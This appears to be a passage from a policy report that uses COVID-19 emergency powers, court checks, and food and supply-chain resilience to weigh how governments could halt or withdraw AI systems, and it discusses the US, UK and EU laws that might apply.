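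According to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026), rule by decree ended only on 14 May 2026, after Orbán lost an election. The incoming prime minister, Péter Magyar, had asked the old government to extend the decree powers to the end of the month, because about 160 decrees were still in force and would all have lapsed at once. The old government refused. Although the new government had been elected to end rule by decree, it could not simply drop the decrees, so the new parliament turned emergency decrees into statutes, including subsidised fuel prices and a cap on shops' profit margins.

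### Britain's old law and its new one

The government imposed England's lockdown under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, to which Parliament had added broad powers against epidemics in 2008. The Act has an urgent procedure, described in *Francis v The Secretary of State for Health And Social Care*, that lets ministers make regulations first and gives Parliament 28 days to approve them. The lockdown regulations took effect at 1 p.m. on 26 March 2020, an hour and a half before ministers put them before Parliament. Ministers had to review the regulations every 21 days, and the regulations were due to expire after six months.

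The businessman Simon Dolan challenged the lockdown in court, arguing partly that the Act did not allow ministers to confine the whole population. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It said Parliament had changed the law in 2008 to deal with a modern epidemic, and a power to restrict only particular people or groups would have been useless for that (Judiciary of England and Wales, *Dolan v SSHSC*, 2020).

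Parliament had also passed the 370-page Coronavirus Act 2020 in seven days. The Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020* lists ministers' uses of the law, which included paying furloughed workers' wages, postponing local elections, and giving the Scottish and Northern Irish governments the power to make their own lockdown rules. Ministers did not use the Act to lock down England.

The new Act had better safeguards than the old one. Most of its temporary powers would expire after two years, and every six months the House of Commons had to vote on whether to keep them. The Hansard Society describes the six-month vote as a concession to MPs who thought two years was too long. The vote was a weak check in practice. MPs could only keep or reject the temporary powers as a whole, and The Conversation reports that the government allowed 90 minutes for the first debate and 210 for the second.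 The Commons held three of these votes and kept the powers each time.

Even so, most of them lapsed. The UK government gave up its emergency mental health powers for England in December 2020 and twelve more provisions in March 2021. The rest of the temporary powers expired in March 2022, apart from a few that ministers extended by up to six months. Some provisions were permanent from the start. One temporary rule let coroners hold inquests into suspected COVID-19 deaths without a jury, and Parliament kept it for at least two more years by moving it into an ordinary statute. The 1984 Act power that ministers had actually used to confine people in England has no expiry date.

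Parliament had little control over how ministers used that power. By late 2020 the government had issued 288 sets of coronavirus regulations. By convention, ministers give Parliament at least 21 days' notice of new regulations, but they gave less for 132 of the 200 sets to which the convention applied. Masks became compulsory on public transport in June, three weeks before MPs debated the rule. In *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK*, Moosavian, Walker and Blick argue that Britain had good emergency laws ready but "regressed to panic mode" and rushed through a new one. MPs became more assertive by autumn, and they approved the second lockdown by 516 votes to 38 the day before it began.

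### Why governments declared emergencies

By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared a state of emergency over COVID-19. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, asked whether these declarations were about health or power. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on how much extra power a government gains in an emergency, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media. They also scored how easy it is to declare an emergency. Using data from 158 countries, they then estimated what made a government more likely to declare one on any given day.

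Governments that stood to gain more power from a state of emergency were more likely to declare one. In Bjørnskov and Voigt's analysis, a score 0.1 higher on the measure of power gained was associated with about 2.3 times the odds of a declaration that day (the coefficient is 8.15, and e^0.815 ≈ 2.3). The ease of declaring an emergency made no clear difference. Neither did the number of hospital beds, although governments often said they were acting to protect hospitals.

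In Bjørnskov and Voigt's results, the number of known infections was also a strong predictor of emergency declarations, which contradicts their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. If they used natural logarithms, a doubling of infections was associated with about 2.1 times the odds of a declaration, roughly the same effect as a 0.1 difference in the power score. Governments seem to have responded both to the disease and to the opportunity to use emergency powers.

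The shares of governments that declared an emergency also follow a less regular pattern than the statistical model suggests. The table groups countries by how much power their governments gain in an emergency and by how freely their leaders can issue decrees without one.

| Type of government | Smaller gain in power | Larger gain in power |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies, weak decree powers | 79% | 79% |
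| Democracies, strong decree powers | 41% | 60% |
| Autocracies, weak decree powers | 18% | 57% |
| Autocracies, strong decree powers | 45% | 20% |

In two of the four groups, governments declared emergencies more often when doing so gave them more power. The extra power made no difference in the third group, and in the last, governments that stood to gain more declared fewer emergencies. Among democracies, leaders who could already rule by decree declared fewer emergencies, probably because they had less need to. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring an emergency, and India's government locked down the whole country without involving parliament. A count of declared emergencies therefore misses some of the broadest uses of power.

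Many declarations were also unlawful. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali) identified 115 of 853 emergencies as unlawful and found that autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their own constitutions. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found the opposite during the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were much more likely among democracies and a better rule of law went with a higher risk. One possible reason is that democracies set stricter conditions, which are easier to break in a hurry.

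### Who checked them

Many legal scholars expect the other branches of government to step aside in an emergency. The German jurist Carl Schmitt went further, arguing that law cannot really bind a leader in a crisis. In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) tested this idea by surveying more than a hundred countries in the first months of the pandemic. They found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had all restrained national leaders. Judges insisted on proper procedure, weighed restrictions against the needs of public health, supervised the postponement of elections, and sometimes ordered governments to do more against the virus.

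Malawi's courts blocked a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature. Lesotho's High Court ruled that the prime minister had dissolved parliament illegally. But a ruling works only if the government obeys it. El Salvador's courts ruled against President Nayib Bukele three times over arbitrary arrests. He defied them, and in May 2021 he orchestrated the removal of the judges involved.

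Bjørnskov and Voigt are less hopeful about the same record. Dozens of successful lawsuits show that judges did their job, but also that governments repeatedly overstepped their powers. Judicial checks can also harm public health. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* notes that some courts forced governments to withdraw useful quarantine and testing rules.

The best evidence on the extent of abuse comes from V-Dem, an institute in Gothenburg that measures democracy. Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic backsliding*, built an index of seven kinds of violation: discrimination, breaches of rights that governments may never suspend, abusive enforcement, emergency measures without a time limit, sidelining the legislature, official disinformation, and restrictions on the media. Ordinary lockdowns and postponed elections do not count. Researchers scored each violation from 0 to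 3, except for missing time limits, which they scored from 0 to 2:

*index = sum of the seven scores ÷ 20*

*Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) followed 144 countries until June 2021. A country with the worst scores for media restrictions and time limits, and no other violations, would get (3 + 2) ÷ 20 = 0.25. That counts as moderate, since major violations begin at 0.35.

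| Violations | Countries, spring 2020 | Countries, spring 2021 | Worst level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 34 | 13 |
| Minor | 31 | 49 | 30 |
| Moderate | 59 | 42 | 57 |
| Major | 37 | 19 | 44 |

Abuse was common, but it became less so before the pandemic ended. Of the 44 countries with major violations at some point, 14 were democracies. The most frequent problem was pressure on the media, which was severe in 98 countries. That figure probably exaggerates the pandemic's effect, because the researchers could not always separate new restrictions from old ones.

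Breaking democratic standards did not appear to save lives either, since Edgell and colleagues found no link between violations and reported COVID-19 deaths. Autocracies may have hidden more of their deaths, making their record look better than it was, so more accurate data would probably not strengthen the case that violations saved lives.

Elections recovered quickly. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule. Slower damage to democracy is harder to rule out, because V-Dem's data on violations stop in mid-2021. *International Day of Democracy* (Bederke, 2020) cites research by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney showing that democracies are more likely to decline during a declared emergency. Leaders who already want more power may also be quicker to declare an emergency,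 so emergencies may be a symptom of decline as well as a cause.

### When American judges refused

American judges mostly deferred to officials at first. As Reason's *Why Didn't COVID-19 Kill the Constitution?* puts it, they "were afraid of the virus" like everyone else. State courts in Wisconsin and Michigan then struck down emergency orders in 2020, and in the next two years the Supreme Court blocked two national measures because the government had claimed more power than old laws gave it.

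The first measure was a ban on evicting tenants, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) introduced in September 2020 to keep people from moving into crowded homes. The CDC relied on a 1944 law that lets health officials make rules they consider necessary to stop diseases spreading between states, and that gives examples such as fumigation and pest extermination. On 26 August 2021, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Congress had meant measures like those examples, and that an eviction ban covering most of the country went far beyond them. By then the ban had been in force for most of a year.

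The second was a rule requiring employers with at least 100 workers to make them either get vaccinated or take weekly tests and wear masks. It would have covered about 84 million people. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued it in November 2021 under a 1970 workplace safety law. On 13 January 2022, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor*, the Court blocked it, again by six to three. The majority reasoned that COVID-19 was a danger of everyday life and, for most workers, not specific to their jobs. The same day, the Court allowed a vaccine requirement for staff at health facilities that receive federal money, because the law behind it dealt directly with patients' safety.

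The Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorize any agency decision of vast economic and political importance. An order to halt AI development would be such a decision.

State legislatures went further than the courts. At least 47 states considered limits on their governors' emergency powers and more than two dozen adopted some, according to a count cited by Reason. Several set time limits or required the legislature to approve extensions. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, calls the backlash a shortsighted overcorrection. If Schwab is right, the reaction to governors' extensive use of power during COVID-19 may leave some governors with too little in the next emergency.

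### What existing law could do to AI

A government that wanted to stop an AI system today would probably start by searching its old laws, as governments did in March 2020. Withdrawing a system that people already use is usually easier than stopping a company from training a new one.

**The US Defense Production Act.** Congress passed this law in 1950, during the Korean War, to make industry serve national defence. It lets the president require companies to put government orders first, and allocate materials, services and facilities. President Trump used it in March 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators. In theory, a president could interrupt a training run by directing a data centre's computing power to government work. But Congress designed the law to increase production, and it contains no general power to ban a product. It is more useful for gathering information than for banning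 products. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to make developers report on their largest training runs, but Trump later revoked the order.

**US emergency economic powers.** Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, then freeze foreign assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The president could use these powers to cut off a foreign AI company or to stop an American data centre from selling computing power to foreign customers. The act is poorly suited to restricting an American company that trains a model at home.

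The 1977 Act also exempts information and informational materials. This exemption helped TikTok defeat an attempted ban in court in 2020, and an AI company might try the same argument. In February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected another broad reading of the Act, ruling that the president could not use it to impose tariffs. These emergencies are hard to end because the president can renew them every year, and Congress must pass a law to end one, which the president may veto. Presidents have renewed the emergency declared over the 1979 Iranian hostage crisis for more than 45 years.

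The UK's **Civil Contingencies Act 2004** offers the broadest power of the four. Ministers can make emergency regulations with nearly the force of an Act of Parliament. They can ban particular activities or confiscate property, and could probably close a data centre. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and it must have happened or be about to happen. Ministers must also need the new rules urgently because existing laws might not be enough. An AI system that was disabling the electricity grid would clearly qualify, but a worrying laboratory test result might not.

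The safeguards are correspondingly strict. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days even if they do, although ministers can then make new ones. The regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act. A UK Parliament committee notes that the government chose not to use the 2004 Act against COVID-19. Ministers argued that they had enough time to pass ordinary legislation, but relying on the 1984 Act instead also let them avoid the tighter parliamentary control in the 2004 Act. No government has used these emergency powers, and British ministers could not use them to stop an AI training run in the United States.

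**The EU AI Act** is the only one of these laws written for AI. The European Commission can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and require a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. These powers took effect in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act generally does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. So even if the Commission kept a dangerous model from European customers, its developer could continue training it or using it internally.

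None of these laws gives a government clear and lasting power to stop an American company from training a model in America, where many of the largest developers are. The bills before Congress in December 2026 would provide more direct authority. Until something like them passes, a president who acted in a hurry would have to interpret an old statute broadly. Judges might block the order, as they did with the vaccine rule, or defer at first and let it stand for most of a year, as they did with the eviction ban.

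### The case against drastic action

Some critics fear that governments would have too much power over AI rather than too little. One is Roger Bate, who wrote *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* for the Brownstone Institute, a think tank critical of lockdowns. Bate says he was optimistic about technology until governments responded to the uncertainty of the pandemic with sweeping measures, treated dissent as a moral failing and rarely admitted mistakes. Because people who want to restrain AI have to rely on these same institutions, he worries that fear of AI could justify permanent emergency rule over computing, research and information. He argues that extraordinary powers "are rarely surrendered willingly".

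Hungary and the American emergencies that presidents renew for decades support Bate's view, but the wider record is better than he suggests. Britain's temporary powers mostly lapsed on time, American legislatures took powers away from their governors, and the number of countries with major violations fell by almost half in a year. Bate also trusts private companies more than states because companies face competition and lawsuits. Those pressures work for ordinary harms, but a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs many times what it is worth.

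Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to drastic measures for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly even when inventions come quickly. They expect people to keep control of AI through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. If so, measures meant to contain a superintelligence would do more harm than good. Licensing requirements and limits on openly available models would concentrate AI in a few companies, which would reduce competition and make society more vulnerable if one of them failed. Fewer outsiders could study the models or build defences against misuse.

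Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from any source. Governments could strengthen cybersecurity, require companies to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. These steps would be useful even if AI proved more dangerous than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, whereas a mistaken ban would do significant harm.

Much depends on whether familiar controls keep working as AI becomes more capable. Rapid technical progress alone does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is about how quickly society adopts AI and whether people can control it. But if a system did escape control, some forms of resilience would come too late, and having waited could do far more harm than an unnecessary pause. Their objection is stronger against a broad, permanent ban based on a hypothetical danger than against a short, specific halt after investigators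 have traced a harm to AI.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, takes a position between the two. He accepts that AI needs some restrictions but wants them to address specific, measurable risks. He is particularly worried about a few people gaining control of advanced AI, and thinks restricting access could make this more likely. He also notes that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI more slowly than the executive, so they may be unable to keep up with a government that uses it. Barak works for a company that broad restrictions would hurt, but his argument applies to his employer's power as well as the government's.

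His point about speed also limits how much comfort we should take from the checks on governments in 2020. Ginsburg and Versteeg's *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive* explains that knowledge and the capacity to respond were spread throughout each country. The pandemic also moved slowly enough for courts and legislatures to intervene, and national leaders needed local governments to carry out their orders. An AI emergency could differ in all three ways. A few companies and security agencies might hold most of the information, events might move in days, and a national government could close a data centre without local governments' help. It would look more like a national security crisis, in which leaders usually face fewer checks. But a halt would affect rich companies with good lawyers, which would be much better placed to sue than most people were under lockdown.

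Abolishing emergency powers would probably not prevent abuse. Bjørnskov and Voigt found in earlier research that countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions declare emergencies more often than countries with them. They recommend strict time limits, laws that expire with the emergency unless parliament passes them again in the normal way, and court review afterwards.

A time limit would be harder to choose for AI than for a virus. In 2020 governments could use falling infections and hospital admissions to decide when to start lifting a lockdown. A halt to AI training would have no comparable signal unless the law set one in advance, such as a safety test that a model has to pass. Otherwise ministers would have to decide at each renewal whether the danger was over, with little evidence to go on.

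## Why food supply and logistics held

People can obey a stay-at-home order for long only if they can still buy food, and in March 2020 many feared they would not be able to. Shoppers in rich countries emptied the shelves of pasta, flour and toilet paper, and supermarkets limited how much each customer could buy. On 31 March the heads of WHO, the World Trade Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) warned that uncertainty about food could set off a wave of export restrictions and cause a real shortage. Three weeks later the head of the UN's World Food Programme said the number of people in acute hunger could rise from 135 million to 265 million by the end of the year.

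Most shelves filled up again within weeks. Farmers harvested a record cereal crop in 2020, and FAO's index of world food prices fell by about a tenth between January and May. Over the whole year it averaged only 3% more than in 2019. Shoppers in rich countries faced higher meat prices and less choice, but their governments never had to ration food. Markets in poor countries usually had food too, though many more people could not afford it.

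The continued supply of food during the pandemic is the best evidence for the sixth premise, that society can withstand drastic action. How far this evidence applies to AI depends on why the food supply held.

### How the food kept moving

The pandemic came at a lucky time for food supply. Hepburn, Laborde and colleagues (2020) note in *COVID-19 and Food Export Restrictions* that food stocks were ample and that food and oil were fairly cheap. World cereal stocks exceeded three months' consumption. Grain farming also suits a lockdown, because it needs only a few people, who work with machines far apart and outdoors. Fruit and vegetable growers, who rely on seasonal workers, had a harder time. Germany barred foreign seasonal workers in late March, then let farmers fly them in from eastern Europe in April.

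Lockdown rules exempted the people who produced and moved food. On 19 March the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a list of essential workers. It was only advice, but many states used it in their stay-at-home orders. The list covered farm workers, meat packers and lorry drivers, as well as those who ran data centres, payment systems and phone networks. Britain published its own list of "key workers", whose children could still go to school.

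The exemptions took time to work. India announced its lockdown four hours in advance, and police stopped lorries that the rules allowed to travel. In Europe, new border checks caused queues of lorries tens of kilometres long between Germany and Poland. On 23 March the European Commission asked member states to open "green lanes", where any freight vehicle should cross the border within 15 minutes, including health checks. At sea, cargo kept moving partly because crews could not go home. By late 2020 about 400,000 seafarers were still aboard after their contracts had ended.

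Restaurants and canteens closed almost overnight, so the food they would have served had to reach people through shops. Americans had been spending about half of their food budget away from home. There was enough food, but much of it came in the wrong packaging. British mills, for instance, normally sold only about 4% of their flour in shops, and they had enough flour but could not fill small bags fast enough. American dairy farmers who supplied schools and restaurants poured milk away while shops limited how much customers could buy. *Beef supply chains and the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes how restaurant suppliers began to serve grocers, partly by selling meat in bulk packs, and how regulators waived some labelling rules to help them.

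### Why export bans did not spread

Export bans could still have caused a crisis despite a good harvest. They had helped cause one in 2007–08, when prices were already rising because of expensive energy, poor harvests and rules requiring biofuel in petrol. Some rice exporters restricted sales to protect their own consumers, which raised prices for everyone else, and importers rushed to buy before prices rose further.

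*Learning from earlier crises* (2020), from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), reports that during that crisis the Philippines tried to buy as much rice in about four months as it normally imported in a year. The price of rice rose from $300 a ton in late 2007 to almost $800 by June 2008. *Making a Difference* cites IFPRI's conclusion that bad policies, such as export restrictions, caused most of the increase. The panic eased after Japan announced that it would sell rice from its reserves.

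In 2020 IFPRI's researchers set up a tracker to see whether the same thing was happening again. They searched the news in six languages for export restrictions and compared them with those of the earlier crisis. The table shows the comparison Hepburn and colleagues drew from the tracker.

| | 2007–08 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that announced food export restrictions | 33 | 22 |
| Value of the trade affected | $43 billion | $21 billion |
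| Energy content of the food affected (billion kcal) | 493,000 | 227,000 |
| Countries that taxed exports | 9 | 0 |

By these measures, the 2020 restrictions affected about half as much trade. Hepburn and colleagues also say the restrictions affected about 5% of traded calories, just over a quarter of the earlier level, which is hard to reconcile with the energy figures in the table. The tracker probably overstates the restrictions. Laborde, Mamun and Parent (2020), in *Documentation for the COVID-19 Food Trade Policy Tracker*, explain that it counted Russia's wheat quota as affecting 13.2% of the world's wheat trade, although the quota was too large to limit exports in its first few weeks. Many of the restrictions were brief. Vietnam suspended new rice contracts in late March and resumed normal exports in May.

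This doesn't show that governments had learned restraint. At least a dozen countries restricted food exports in both crises. Stocks were full and oil was cheap in 2020, so most other governments had little reason to restrict exports, and importers had little reason to panic. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up grain prices in 2022, governments began restricting exports again, and India banned most wheat exports.

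### The meat plants

The food system came closest to breaking in meat processing. Slaughterhouse staff work side by side in cold rooms, so the exemption that kept them at work also helped the virus spread among them. *COVID‐19 and the Canadian cattle/beef sector* reports almost 900 infections at one plant in Alberta and more than 500 among the 2,600 workers at another. The first plant closed temporarily and the second slowed down. By mid-May, Canadian beef slaughter was 54% below its first-quarter level.

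In the United States, plants were slaughtering 34.8% fewer cattle at the end of April than a year before. *Meat Production and Supply Chain Under COVID-19 Scenario* puts the loss of pig processing capacity at up to 45%. A few outbreaks could do so much damage because the industry depends on a small number of huge plants. According to *COVID-19 Effects on Livestock Production*, 12 of the 670 federally inspected cattle plants slaughter 52% of the animals, and 14 of the 619 pig plants slaughter 59%. If those 12 cattle plants lost two thirds of their capacity, national slaughter would fall by about 35% (0.52 × ⅔), which is roughly the drop at the worst point. The other 658 plants would have to increase their output by 72% to make up the loss.

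Farmers couldn't stop their animals growing in the meantime. By mid-June, 3.2 million pigs were waiting for slaughter, and some farmers had killed healthy animals because they had nowhere to send them. Cattle can wait longer. *Characterization of Fed Cattle Mobility during the COVID-19 Pandemic* finds that plants slaughtered 22% fewer cattle over eight weeks from 5 April, while beef output fell by 17.9% over a similar nine-week period. Beef output probably fell less in part because cattle got heavier as they waited.

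On 28 April President Trump signed an order under the Defense Production Act to keep the plants open. Companies put up screens, spaced out their workers and restricted car-sharing, and slaughter recovered during May. It is hard to say how much the order contributed, because plants were already reopening as staff recovered.

Consumers went without some cuts of beef and pork for a few weeks, but some of that recovery harmed workers' health. *Meat Production and Supply Chain Under COVID-19 Scenario* cites evidence that closing plants reduced infections, while plants allowed to run their production lines faster reported more infections. A congressional inquiry counted at least 59,000 infections and 269 deaths among workers at the five largest meatpacking companies in the first year of the pandemic.

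### What ran short

Health workers faced much worse shortages than shoppers did. On 3 March 2020, WHO reported that surgical mask prices had risen sixfold since the outbreak began and that the price of N95 respirators, which filter air more finely, had tripled. Hospitals everywhere wanted the same goods at once, about half of the world's masks came from China, and many governments banned exports. But masks are simple to make, and Chinese factories raised daily output from about 20 million to more than 100 million by the end of February. By the summer, supplies were much better in most rich countries.

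The supply of computer chips took far longer to recover than the supply of food. Car makers cancelled orders in spring 2020 because they expected a slump, and chip makers sold the capacity to producers of laptops and games consoles. When car sales recovered, chip factories had no spare capacity. A chip takes months to make and a new factory takes years to build, so car makers produced millions fewer vehicles in 2021 than they had planned. They couldn't finish a car if even one cheap chip was missing, whereas shoppers who can't find pasta can buy rice.

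Container shipping broke down at about the same time. People stuck at home bought goods instead of holidays and restaurant meals, while outbreaks closed factories and ports. Export Finance Australia's *Supply chain pressures may have peaked* reports that port delays tied up 11.5% of the world's shipping capacity in late 2021. Sending a large container overseas cost about $1,400 on average in 2019 and over $10,000 in September 2021.

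The Federal Reserve Bank of New York combines such strains in one number, which its economists explain in Liberty Street Economics' *Global Supply Chain Pressure Index* (2023). They use 27 sets of data. Manufacturers in seven economies report their delivery times, backlogs and stocks of materials, which makes 21, and the other six track the cost of sea and air freight. Deliveries can be late simply because customers are ordering more, so the economists first remove the part of each figure that demand explains:

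*supply strain = observed value − value predicted from new orders*

They then use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the pattern many series share, and express the result in standard deviations from its historical average. Zero is normal, and a positive number means more strain than usual.

The index peaked at 4.3 at the end of 2021 and fell to 0.9 by September 2022. PYMNTS's *Fed Data Shows Global Supply Chain Pressure Hits 4-Year High* gives the record as 4.47, in December 2021, because the bank revises old values. The worst strain therefore came more than 18 months after the first lockdowns. Although the index is corrected for demand, some of that strain was probably a delayed effect of demand, since a queue outside a port can outlast the orders that caused it. Anyone judging the world's supply chains in summer 2020 would have overestimated how sturdy they were.

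### Hunger with food in the markets

FAO estimates how many people regularly get too little food energy. Its first estimate for the pandemic, reported in Devex's *Dire warnings for pandemic era hunger levels realized, report shows*, was that 118 million more people were hungry in 2020 than in 2019. The latest estimates, in FAO, IFAD, UNICEF, WFP and WHO's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026), put hunger at 8.6% of the world's population in 2022 and 7.8%, or 645 million people, in 2025. Raja (2026), in *UN: Global hunger stays stubbornly high*, quotes a calculation by the expert panel IPES-Food that the 2025 total is still 61 million above 2019. By the same figures, the 2022 total was about 104 million above 2019. These numbers are uncertain, and the range for 2025 is 608 to 696 million.

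Hunger rose in 2020 despite a record harvest and world prices close to 2019 levels, which suggests that lost income caused more of the increase than lost supply did. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1981 that people often starve because they can't afford food rather than because there isn't any. Suppose a family earns $100 a week and spends $60 on food. If prices rise by 10%, the same food costs $66, and the family can manage by cutting back elsewhere. If a lockdown halves its earnings to $50, the family goes hungry even if prices haven't changed.

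Poverty also rose, as one would expect if lost income was the main cause. Lizarazo, Piazza and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in October 2021 that 65 to 75 million more people were in poverty than pre-pandemic trends implied.

The two causes partly overlap. Lockdowns closed street markets, food prices rose faster in some poor countries than on world markets, and closed schools stopped serving meals to hundreds of millions of children. Supply also became a bigger problem later. FAO's food price index averaged 28% higher in 2021 than in 2020, and the war in Ukraine then pushed it higher. Lockdowns can explain little of the later hunger in Africa, where the share of people going hungry did not peak until 2024, at 20.3%. IPES-Food blames conflict, climate shocks, debt and dependence on imported food.

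### Paying people to stay at home

Rich countries could close workplaces for months because their governments replaced much of the income that people lost. The IMF's *Database of Country Fiscal Measures in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) records $10.8 trillion in extra spending and tax relief by September 2021, or 10.2% of annual world output. Governments offered another $6.1 trillion in loans, guarantees and similar support.

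| Country | Extra spending and tax relief (% of GDP) | Loans, guarantees and similar support (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.5 | 2.4 |
| United Kingdom | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| Germany | 15.3 | 27.8 |
| India | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Ethiopia | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Nigeria | 2.4 | – |
| Myanmar | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The IMF warns against using these figures to compare countries closely, because their circumstances differed. Some are also upper limits. Italy announced guarantees worth about 35% of its GDP, but lenders had used only about a quarter of them.

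The gap in support between rich and poor countries is too large for such problems to explain. The Rio Times' *Rich countries will spend four times more against the crisis* reports IMF averages of 16% of GDP in rich countries, 4% in emerging economies and 2% in low-income countries. The gap is far wider in dollars per person, with American support at about $16,000 and Ethiopia's at about $20.

Poor countries spent less mainly because they could not borrow as cheaply. Between 2019 and 2020, budget deficits grew from 3.0% to 10.8% of GDP in advanced economies, but only from 3.9% to 5.2% in low-income countries, according to Lizarazo and colleagues. Advanced economies and China accounted for more than 90% of the increase in the world's debt that year, as the IMF reported.

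The spending seems to have worked. The World Economic Forum's *How fiscal support is boosting our COVID-19 recovery* (2022) reports that new fiscal measures raised economic activity and confidence and reduced unemployment, though the effect varied with the type of measure and the stage of the pandemic. The spending also left governments less room to borrow in a later crisis, because world government debt rose from 84% of output in 2019 to 99% in 2020. Closures were therefore bearable where a government could borrow enough to pay for them, but in much of the world families under lockdown had to choose between breaking the rules and going hungry.

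### Whether societies could afford to halt AI

This record suggests that societies which paid for lockdowns could also afford drastic action against AI. World output fell by 3.1% in 2020, when it might otherwise have grown by about 3%, so the pandemic and the response to it cost roughly 6% of a year's output. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres for AI. If a halt to training cancelled all of that spending, the direct loss would be roughly 1% of world output. The indirect losses could be larger, because share prices would fall and people would wait longer for medicines or other benefits that better AI might bring. Still, few households would lose their income, and food deliveries would continue.

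Switching off AI systems that people already use is different. The table gives rough judgements of how four measures would affect food and freight.

| Measure | What would stop | Likely effect on food and freight |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to training | Work on new models | Little at first |
| Withdrawal of one model | Services that depend on it | Small if companies can switch to another model, serious if they can't |
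| Withdrawal of all advanced models | Any forecasting, ordering, programming or customer service that uses them | Delays and errors wherever staff can no longer do the work themselves |
| Shutdown of data centres | Payments, stock control and communications, as well as AI | Shortages within days |

Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT out of the country for most of April 2023 without visible harm to the economy, but few businesses depended on it then. Withdrawing AI becomes more disruptive as companies build it into their work and stop training people to do without it. This weakens Martin's hope of a strong late reaction, because a government that waits until the danger is obvious will cause the most disruption by acting. Companies that rely on one model may be unable to finish their work without it, just as the car makers in 2021 could not finish cars that lacked a single part.

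In 2020 the poorest countries had the most trouble paying for closure, but the countries that would lose most from an AI shutdown are mainly rich ones, which can borrow to compensate people. The pandemic is a good guide to what would happen if only AI training stopped, but a much weaker one to a sudden withdrawal of AI that hospitals, banks and food distributors already use.

### Whether food would keep coming if software failed

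The other inference, that a world which fed itself through a pandemic could also get through a disruption caused by AI, is weaker because the virus did not damage machines. Electricity, phones and card payments kept working throughout 2020, so office staff could work from home, families could order groceries online, and governments could send relief payments electronically. Togo used machine learning to find the poorest people and paid them by mobile phone. An AI system that attacked computer networks, or a government that shut networks down to stop such a system, could take away the tools that made the lockdowns bearable.

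Large food stocks like those of 2020 would be less useful in such an emergency. They protect against a bad harvest, but mills, lorries and shops need working software to process, transport and sell the grain. Supermarkets keep only a few days' supply of fresh food and reorder it automatically as customers buy it.

Past cyberattacks give some idea of how food supply and logistics would hold up if their computers failed. In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya disabled the computers of the shipping company Maersk. Staff took bookings by hand and still moved about 80% of the usual volume while engineers rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The rebuild was possible partly because one copy of a vital database had survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. In 2021 criminals forced the meat company JBS to stop its American beef plants, which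 handled about a fifth of the country's beef, but most reopened within days. A cyberattack on Britain's Co-op in 2025 left gaps on its shelves for weeks, including on some Scottish islands where people had few other shops.

These cases are mildly encouraging, since each time people improvised and the food or freight kept moving. But each attack hit one company in a working economy, with suppliers, banks and rivals that could help. A failure of widely used software can hit many companies at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers in a few hours, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company soon found the fault, and technicians could repair the machines one by one. That approach would not work against an AI system that kept finding new ways in.

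Concentration makes this worse, as it did with meat. When a dozen plants slaughter half of a country's cattle, a few outbreaks can cause a national shortage. Many businesses likewise depend on a handful of cloud and AI companies. The events of 2020 are good evidence that societies can cope with missing workers for several months, but the evidence on missing software covers only days or weeks, and usually only part of the economy.

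### An essential-services exemption for AI

A government that restricted AI in an emergency would probably need an equivalent of the essential-worker lists. It could exempt uses rather than companies, so that an AI company could keep serving hospitals, power grids and food distributors but not its other customers. To limit the risk, the government could allow only versions that had been in use for some time, forbid further training, and cap each user's computing power. Each exemption could expire after a few weeks unless the user showed it still had no safe substitute.

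The 2020 lists of essential businesses suggest that companies will argue they belong on any such list, and that officials in a hurry may agree. Florida counted professional wrestling as essential that April because it was televised to a national audience. It may also be hard to tell what an AI model is being used for. An inspector could see whether a restaurant was open, but a general-purpose model running in a single data centre can plan deliveries for one customer and write malicious software for another.

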